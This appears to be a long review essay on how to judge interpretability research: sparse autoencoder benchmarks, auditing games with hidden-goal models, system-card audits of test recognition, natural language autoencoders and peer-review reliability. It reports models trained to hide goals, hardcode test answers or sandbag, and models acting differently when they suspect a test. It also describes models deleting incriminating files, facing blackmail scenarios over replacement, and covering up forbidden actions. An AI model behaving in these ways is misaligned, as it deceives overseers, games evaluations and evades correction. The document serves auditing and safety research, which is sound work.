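An answer with full marks for concept, instruction-following and fluency scores 2. One that gets 2 for concept and fluency but 1 for instruction-following scores 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the total zero, so a method gets no credit for making the model write fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge when the user asked for a recipe.

| Method | Detection (0.5 = chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
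|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations separately for texts with and without the concept, then subtracts one average from the other. It beat the SAEs on both tests, as did a new method by Wu and colleagues, which scored 0.543 for steering.

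In the two SAE rows, using labelled examples to choose the feature raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many published labels were bad and that a better feature was often available. Wu and colleagues blame part of the SAEs' poor results on the automatic labelling, which tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. But better labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the better-chosen features steered no better and detected concepts about as well as a method that only counts words.

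In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their posts by topic, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag. After filtering out rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches and adjusted the steering strength for each one. On several forums, these features came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, though they still did worse than prompting.

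The rebuttal shows that some SAE features work well for steering what a model writes, but not that an SAE will contain such a feature for whichever concept a user needs, because the researchers started from the features and kept the best ones. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the original ones, so some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering a kind of controlled damage, and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

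In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Some users disguise their intent with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained classifiers on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. They hoped a classifier built from a few readable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks. But the SAE classifiers did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect and took much less compute. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

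Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result over many datasets. SAE probes sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs could also expose spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers later found that simple methods could do the same. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes repeatedly finding an apparent advantage for SAEs and then matching it with simple methods, and says they had really wanted SAEs to win. The two projects are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but a negative result is fairly credible when the researchers who publish it had hoped for a positive one.

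All of these tests start from a concept that somebody has already named and can illustrate with examples. Probes need such a concept, so the comparison suits them. An SAE doesn't need a list of concepts, so it could help find a problem that nobody has thought of. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. Testing whether an SAE helps with discovery requires a model that contains something unexpected.

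### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw or hidden goal into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers can then tell whether the investigators succeeded. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective, which involved exploiting flaws in how the model was scored during training.

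This result was encouraging for auditing, but four teams are too few to show how much any tool contributed. A team might succeed because of an SAE or because one member had a clever idea. Games with human investigators are also hard to repeat, because someone who has learned the answer can't play again. A later project gave the same model to AI agents, which can start fresh each time.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models. The researchers chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. They trained four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, for each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess,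 using a weaker method for one of each pair and a stronger method for the other.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

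The most effective tools used only the target's inputs and outputs, not its internals. With the best one, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Making the target write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%, and dictating the first words of the target's answers raised it to 51.6%. When the agent used these techniques without a helper, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, slightly less often than with chat alone.

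Five tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made little difference for models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit overall on any type of model.

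Still, SAEs made a large difference in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared when users discussed specific laws. For one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

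The SAE helped the agent more than having no tool, but less than the alternatives did. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Comparing the SAE only with no tool would have made it look very useful and hidden that other tools worked better.

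A tool may also fail because of the person or agent using it. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the SAE found features for the input and output formats used in programming contests, which was a strong clue. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort following these up.

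A human expert or a more capable agent might have made better use of the programming clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. A low score in AuditBench is therefore weaker evidence against a tool than it looks. A high score may overstate a tool's usefulness, because the target models were deliberately trained to have narrow faults, and such training can leave unusually clear traces. The main results also come from a single base model.

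Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is aiming for. AuditBench doesn't refute this, but it shows that careful prompting can get further than one might expect. However, in an auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, prompting alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

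*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a newer auditing method. The auditor trains between 3% and 25% of a LoRA adapter's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. This can reveal whether the model already has the behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked on models with implanted behaviours and also found some behaviours that had arisen naturally in open models. However, the auditor has to think of the behaviour first, and the paper does not compare the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

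### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

AI companies publish system cards describing how they tested their new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues list this audit among their examples of highly actionable work.

The most important test used 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence before an inspection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action in none of them, but in over 80% of its answers it remarked that the situation looked like a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could get the same perfect score.

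To see what had changed during training, Anthropic trained an SAE on one version of the model and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On tests of misalignment, the features whose activity increased most included one each for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. Nobody had to list these concepts beforehand, and tests that use known concepts don't cover this kind of discovery.

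The researchers then tried to suppress the model's recognition of tests by steering against each of 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features, four of them from this comparison. The other four required no SAE. The researchers made these by subtracting the activations for one prompt, such as a statement that the assistant is having a conversation, from those for another, such as a statement that it is being tested. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Steering against most of them produced misaligned actions in 0–5% of the scenarios, and steering against the most effective ones did so in 8–9%.

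The effect depended heavily on the test set, as the table shows. Claude Sonnet 4 is the previous model in the series.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

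The interpretability experiment doesn't establish that the model's real rate of misbehaviour was about 8%. That figure is the highest from 14 attempts on one test set, and Anthropic chose the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without making the answers incoherent. A steered model also differs from an unsteered model that believes its situation is real. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussion. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made it stop considering the ethics or damaged its reasoning.

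In a control experiment, steering against ten random SAE features with equal force produced no misaligned actions, so the effect was not due to just any disturbance. This control was matched only to the SAE features, because the vectors made from pairs of prompts varied in size. Anthropic also ran 1,000 trials on an early version of the model without steering. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the good behaviour. Anthropic notes that even with steering, the rates of misaligned actions stayed below those of Claude Sonnet 4.

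It is debatable how much of this should count in favour of SAEs. Anyone reading the answers could have suspected a problem, since the model kept writing that it was in a test, and one of the vectors made from a pair of prompts was enough to make it delete the files. The SAE added a comparison across training, which pointed to the same problem without anyone having to suspect it first. Steering added evidence that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, which would have been very hard to get from the answers alone.

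It is also unclear which decision the audit changed. Anthropic concluded that its tests need to be more realistic and recommended looking inside models as a standard part of safety testing. The conclusion about realism would have been reasonable anyway, given how often the model mentioned being tested. Orgad and colleagues count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made, so the audit's rating looks a little too high.

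### Internal methods in 2026

Anthropic has continued to use these methods. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it made a similar attempt to suppress the model's recognition of tests, and used features to investigate cases where the model deceived people by leaving things out. In February 2026, Anthropic described activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (which estimate how features cause a particular output) as practical tools in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on such white-box methods.

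By June, the opening summaries of the system cards included findings about the models' internals. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

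This is uptake, because people responsible for assessing a product are using the methods. But all these cards come from Anthropic, which develops many of the methods itself. They show that its auditors find the tools useful enough to keep using, and are much weaker evidence about whether an outside auditor with limited time would choose them.

SAEs now have competition even for unsupervised discovery. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of features with ordinary text. Their method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two language models. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that explanation alone. Training rewards them for reducing the error. The measure of success is the fraction of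 variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and $\bar h$ the average one. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An auditor can read the explanations directly, but someone has to work out what each SAE feature means. SAEs can also miss concepts altogether. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test where the researchers knew what those features were.

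Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in an auditing game based on one by Marks and colleagues. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Agents with an NLA found this motivation more often than agents with other tools. They could do so without the model's training data, which agents in earlier work had needed. The method's inventors ran this test themselves, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

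SAEs are still useful alongside NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE features to check what the NLAs produced, including in a case where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. The researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active when the model processed the question.

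Researchers' expectations of SAEs are now much lower than they were in 2024. Jørgensen and Hansen, whose own results are favourable, write that the optimism has faded and that SAEs are not the panacea people once took them for. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reports getting no help at all from SAEs in interpretability research, but still considers them the best attempt so far to separate out the concepts a model uses. Practical tests suggest that a probe or a prompt is the better choice for someone who can name a concept and collect examples of it. An SAE is worth trying for finding out what has changed in a model, or as a check on another method.

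### Audits without a known answer

The organisers of an auditing game know what is wrong with the model, but auditors of a real model usually don't, and they may never find out whether they were right.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language really being Russian, even before the conversation contained any plausible clue. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

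This may be the best case for actionability in the literature on audits. The explanations led to a specific guess that could easily have been wrong and that the researchers could check without the NLA. An experienced engineer might have suspected the training data anyway, but the explanations at least indicated what kind of fault to look for.

Claims about what a model believes are much harder to check. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined without mentioning a test, but the NLA explanations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what the model believes. NLAs also make false statements about the text the model has just read. An explanation may get the theme right, such as Korean history, but invent a king or a quotation. The researchers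 trust general themes more, as well as claims that recur from one token to the next.

The researchers could not check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so they varied things that ought to affect that belief. They compared tests with ordinary use, made test scenarios more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from recognising tests. Signs of recognition in the NLA explanations rose and fell as expected, even when the model's answers hardly ever mentioned a test. In ordinary use, these signs appeared in only 2 of 50 coding conversations, both about designing tests, and in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

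These results are good evidence that NLAs pick up something related to recognising tests. They can't establish how often the model believes it is being tested, because the count also depends on how the researchers define a positive case. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as positive if even one explanation referred to a test. A stricter rule would give a lower count, and nobody knows the true rate to check either count against.

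An audit may also rely on the same kind of model to do most of the checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the evaluators in that audit came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. NLAs raise the same concern, because both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under investigation and first learn to write explanations from summaries by another Claude model. If all these models share a blind spot, adding another Claude model as a judge won't reveal it.

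## What to do before uptake can be known

Uptake can take years to appear. Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as memories in 2020, ROME followed in 2022, and Hase and colleagues showed only in 2023 that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Reviewers have a few weeks to judge a paper, and a funder may have to choose between two groups before either has produced anything. Researchers have the same problem when deciding whether to spend another month on something that merely looks interesting.

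### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting an idea (treating it as true) from pursuing it (spending time developing it). He thought scientists should accept the approach with the best record of solving important problems, but may reasonably pursue one that is making faster progress than its rivals, even if its record is much shorter. Suppose an old approach has solved 100 problems and now solves two a year, while a new one has solved only five but solves four a year. A scientist can consistently rely on the old approach while working on the new one. Galileo's physics was once like the new approach, in that it explained much less than Aristotle's at first but accounted for several observations that had troubled the Aristotelians.

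A reviewer can therefore doubt the main claim of a descriptive interpretability paper and still think somebody should follow it up. Laudan's measure, the rate of progress, also makes McMullin's idea of untested fertility somewhat more concrete. But a concept coined last month has no rate of progress yet, and an older concept's rate depends on which problems people count.

SAEs show how much it matters which problems are counted. Between October 2023 and May 2024, researchers scaled SAEs from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet and kept improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. By that count, progress was fast. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six colleagues looked back on this period in Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had hoped SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, but wrote that in the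 first six months they learned little about whether this was possible. They could lower the reconstruction error but didn't know what a lower error, still well above zero, meant for an SAE's usefulness. Laudan's rule would have been a good reason to try SAEs in 2023, but applying it would not have revealed that the field was counting the wrong problems.

### Can reviewers tell what will matter?

Some of the best evidence on foresight in machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence oversaw paper selection in 2014 and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each accepted about 44 papers, but only 22 were the same, so a second committee would have replaced about half of the programme. Committees choosing at random would have shared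 about a quarter of their choices. Because the sample is small, the true overlap could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021 again found that about half the accepted papers would change.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, traced much of the disagreement to the reviewers' opinions. They modelled the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ as

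$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is what all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the conference corrects for generosity, then, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper don't share.

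Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked up how often other papers had cited each submission after seven years. They took the logarithm of the counts so that a few famous papers would not dominate, and compared the result with three scores that reviewers had given.

| Reviewers' score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
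| Potential for major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

With a margin of error of about 0.05, the correlation for the quality of accepted papers is indistinguishable from zero. The impact score is more relevant here because it comes close to Laudan's question about pursuit. Reviewers judged whether a paper might have a major impact on part of the community, and were told that a technically strong paper may lead to little further research, while a flawed one may open a new direction. They did slightly better on this score, but a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The two committees also hardly agreed on impact, with a correlation of only 0.27 between their scores.

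Confidence was the best predictor of the three, although reviewers were only rating how sure they were of their own judgement. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt surer about clearly written papers, and that later readers also found those papers easier to use. If so, a well-explained concept may spread further than an equally good but badly explained one.

Reviewers can still tell something about a paper's quality. Accepted papers mostly had good scores, and a correlation with citations is harder to detect within a narrow range. Citations are also a crude measure of influence. Among rejected papers, quality scores did predict citations, though weakly, and Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Even so, one rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence could trace only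 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, so the figures for that group are less certain.

A funder could act on this by using reviewers to remove the weakest proposals and then spreading money widely among the rest, paying little attention to small differences in score. Trying to make reviewers agree more could even do harm. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, they should make different ones, because otherwise every committee will reject the same kind of paper. This could easily happen to descriptive interpretability work. If every reviewer insisted on an improvement on a benchmark, two committees would agree more often, and both would reject a paper that maps a model's features.

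### Two weeks and a test at the end

The Google DeepMind team suggests that researchers who can't wait for uptake look for an early substitute. The team used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now works on problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well, and wants more of the interpretability researchers who share that goal to do the same. It still sees a place for exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity in choosing what to try next, but recommends three precautions.

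Researchers should start in a setting where interesting findings are likely and would matter for more than one reason, such as a deployed model that has deceived its users. The team holds projects on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because such models may have quirks that don't carry over to larger ones. Researchers should also set a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks and advises extending the limit at most once if there is still nothing to test. Finally, researchers should look for a proxy task that would show that their insight is real, and drop the project if they can't find one.

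The proxy task can be as simple as predicting that some intervention will have some effect, and researchers may think of the prediction after seeing their results. But they shouldn't phrase it purely in interpretability's own terms. For example, an SAE feature might affect the model's output and have top examples that all seem to involve a model noticing that it is in a test. The team considers this weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from prompts about tests makes a model blackmail more often. This seems right, because a reader who doubts that SAE features mean anything can still count the cases of blackmail.

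For example, in one project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length before answering. They took text written by such a reasoning model and measured how much its predictions at each token differed from those of the base model it was trained from. The predictions mostly matched. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well too. They guessed that the base model already had this ability but was bad at using it at the right time.

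To test the guess, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. At those points, a steering vector pushed the base model to do so. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned the test at the outset, and doing so would have been hard because the idea came from looking at where the two models differed.

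Older work gives a rough idea of what research these rules might have prevented. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in toy models, a setting that the rules now discourage. The heads would have passed the final test easily, because anyone can repeat a string of random tokens and check whether a model predicts the second copy. Someone applying the rules strictly might still have told the researchers to choose a different model at the start. The final test therefore seems safer to apply to every exploratory project than the advice about settings.

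### Exploring without a target

Jack Lindsey leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic with a looser approach. The Google DeepMind team describes Lindsey's team as taking an interesting question, trying many tools on it and following its curiosity until it finds an explanation. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for validating the result at the end but not particularly helpful during the search, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

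The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a striking result can make a bad target. The team steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and it blackmailed people more often. Researchers who set out to raise the rate of blackmail could have succeeded with a vector that simply makes the model behave worse, without learning anything about whether it recognises tests. Suppressing the model's remarks about tests would have been too easy a target, because several vectors did this completely without leading to any blackmail. The team had to keep experimenting to understand how these vectors differed from the ones that led to blackmail.

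Christina Lu led another project with Lindsey, which started from the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal. They then noticed that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to track how much the model was behaving like an assistant. They could not formulate tests until that point. One such test was whether holding the model at the assistant end of this direction makes it harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. The project might have produced nothing if they had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning, and a two-week limit with a single extension could have ended it too soon.

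The Google DeepMind team accepts that Lindsey's team can do without some of the precautions. It explains that Lindsey's team has excellent judgement about which leads to follow and is often among the first to look inside a new model, where there is a lot left to discover. A funder can check whether a team has early access to new models. Judgement is harder to check, because few researchers believe that theirs is poor and the only good evidence of it is a record of earlier explorations that proved fruitful. Relying on that record would favour established researchers.

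### Glassmakers, Newton and Darwin

David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, answered the Google DeepMind post with a defence of curiosity. When asked about the post at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025, he told the story of Venetian glassmaking, as he recalls in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). Orgad and colleagues cite his case for curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

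The history of glass gives this some support. In the fifteenth century, glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano learned to make an exceptionally clear glass, which they sold as luxury tableware. Clear glass later became essential for telescopes and for microscopes like the one through which Hooke saw cells, uses that no glassmaker of the time could have given as a reason for the work. But the glassmakers did have feedback, since they could see at once whether a new batch was clearer than the last, and their customers paid for the improvement. People also tell this story because glassmaking turned out to matter to science, and many other crafts didn't.

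Exploration is at least quick in interpretability. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau told Mounk that neuroscientists can spend five years looking at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals within minutes. The challenge is to make sense of them. Two weeks is therefore plenty of time to collect data from a model, though it may not be enough to develop a new concept to describe it.

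In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the bolder claim that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories, and that considering only plans that might prove useful within ten years would not have helped them. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from people making incremental improvements.

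Ngo's examples count against only some of the team's advice. Newton could not have explained what mechanics would be good for, but he could check his idea of gravity early on by comparing the Moon's motion with the fall of objects on Earth. That check counts as a prediction in the team's sense, and it came about twenty years before the *Principia*. Darwin is a better example against time limits, because he spent almost five years on HMS *Beagle* and more than twenty after that before publishing *On the Origin of Species*. Both are famous because they succeeded, so to judge whether open-ended curiosity is a good policy, one would also have to count the people who followed theirs for twenty years and found nothing.

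The Google DeepMind team concedes that the most valuable insights may come from undirected work, and says that its own members disagree about how much of it there should be. Some made-up numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that 5 of every 100 exploratory projects would succeed if they ran for a year, or 26 fortnights. Running them all to the end takes 2,600 fortnights of work and yields 5 successes. Now suppose that researchers check every project after a fortnight, and that the check stops 80% of those that would fail, but also 2 of the 5 that would succeed. This leaves 22 projects to finish, at a total cost of

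$$100+22\times 25=650$$

fortnights for 3 successes. The original budget would pay for four such batches, so it would yield 12 successes instead of 5.

But some successes are worth more than others. Suppose one of the five is worth 20 times as much as each of the others and always looks hopeless after a fortnight. The 100 unchecked projects are then worth 24 ordinary successes in total, and the four checked batches together only 12. The case for early checks therefore depends on whether the best ideas are especially likely to look bad at first, not just on how often the checks are wrong. Ngo's argument suggests that they are, but a few famous cases can't settle the question. The NeurIPS data show that early judgements are unreliable, but not that they are biased against the best work.

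The team also expects that there is already too much curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it, and thinks that one more researcher should probably do something more practical. This is compatible with Bau's defense of curiosity, since the team still wants some of the field to do basic research. But the argument depends on what other researchers are doing, which can change quickly.

### Anthropic's new priorities

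For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand models completely, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on research that it expects to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In particular, it wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

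Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the models, not any failure of the old programme. Safety staff often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but this works less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was representing internally when it did such things. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

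The team is still doing what Lindsey calls the basic science of model cognition and generalization, including new work that describes models at different levels of abstraction. Generalization here means how far what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. This research is closely related to the practical work, since anticipating the effects of alignment training requires understanding how it generalizes.

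In Laudan's terms, the team has changed its mind about what to pursue. Lindsey doesn't say that complete decomposition is impossible or that the features found so far aren't real, and the announcement isn't evidence for either claim. In 2025, the Google DeepMind team likewise called ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, and said it could not rule out that more time and investment would make it work.

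Eighteen months can be long enough for exploratory work to prove itself. Induction heads helped to shape H3 within about a year, but they did so as a test for a new kind of language model, which their discoverers were not trying to build. Planning for uptake within 18 months would favour uses that a team can already imagine. A team inside an AI company can get evidence of those uses sooner, because colleagues who audit the models can try out a finding straight away, but that evidence comes from a single group of users with unusual access.

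The change also weakens the argument about proportions. When the Google DeepMind team made that argument in 2025, Anthropic's team was still a major source of long-term work on decomposition. Now that both teams have moved towards nearer goals, a funder outside the companies has more reason to support slow, descriptive research. That reason would disappear if academic researchers had followed the companies' example less than expected and the field still had plenty of such research, so the funder should first find out what others are working on.

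### Judging in hindsight

Some institutions avoid having to predict a paper's influence by waiting. NeurIPS gives a Test of Time award to papers from about ten years earlier. In 2024 it chose two from the 2014 conference, where Cortes and Lawrence ran their experiment. One introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks improve by competing. The other introduced a way for networks to turn one sequence into another, such as a sentence into its translation.

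Ten years is long enough to see which papers people used. But the award considers only papers the conference accepted, so the rejected paper that overtook nearly all the accepted ones could never win. Interpretability has a similar problem, because much of its best-known work never went through a conference. Elhage and colleagues published their analysis of the residual stream on a website, so no conference will give it such an award, however many people use the concept.

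The forum LessWrong holds an annual review of informal writing, which involves a shorter wait. Each December, members nominate posts from the previous year, review them and vote on the best. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* became eligible in December 2026. Early that month, its LessWrong page showed a prediction market's estimate of a 45% chance that it would reach the top fifty.

The Google DeepMind team warns that a proxy task can stop tracking the goal it stands for. For example, a lie detector that works only when a model openly writes that it should lie would do well on such a task but miss real deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the site, objects that the team doesn't specify when or how to do this, or who should do it, so a proxy could fail without anyone noticing.

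This is a fair objection, and exploratory projects make it more serious. Researchers who choose a proxy task after seeing their results can choose one they already expect to pass. It would help if they wrote down the task and the result they expect before running it, and reported any other tasks they tried. But the reviewer could have raised this objection on the day the post appeared. Hindsight is useful only if reviewers also look at what happened afterwards, for instance whether projects with a two-week limit produced more than others. Anthropic's change of priorities doesn't show whether they did, because Lindsey gives different kinds of reasons for it and the team might have made the same change without the post.

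The prediction market may be the most useful part of this arrangement for a funder, because it records a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster's score can be the square of the difference between their probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 45% scores about 0.30 if the post reaches the top fifty and 0.20 if it doesn't. A funder could ask reviewers how likely it is that at least three outside groups will build on a piece of work within two years, then score their answers. After scoring a few dozen forecasts from each reviewer, the funder might be able to tell whether any of them can recognise a fruitful concept early. The NeurIPS results suggest that most reviewers would do only slightly better than someone who gave every paper the same probability.

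## Circularity: when uptake confirms itself

A funder who scores reviewers' forecasts of uptake rewards them for recognising concepts that will become popular. This is worth doing only if popularity is evidence of something good about the concept, and it can fail to be in two ways.

One source of circularity is that the adopters already accept the concept. Suppose some researchers become convinced that networks compute with a particular kind of unit. They teach their students to look for it, review each other's papers, and think well of any paper that finds more examples. People who doubt that the unit exists work on something else, so editors rarely ask them to review these papers. The rising number of papers then shows that the group is growing, and its members' praise for later work shows mainly that the work fits what they already believed.

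Uptake can also confirm itself because adopters rely on each other. A student picks up a term from a tutorial, whose writer took it from a popular paper, whose author had seen everybody else using it. None of them need be committed to the concept, and each may be acting sensibly, since nobody has time to check everything they use. But if five people examined the concept and 995 followed them, the thousand uses provide no more evidence for it than the five examinations did.

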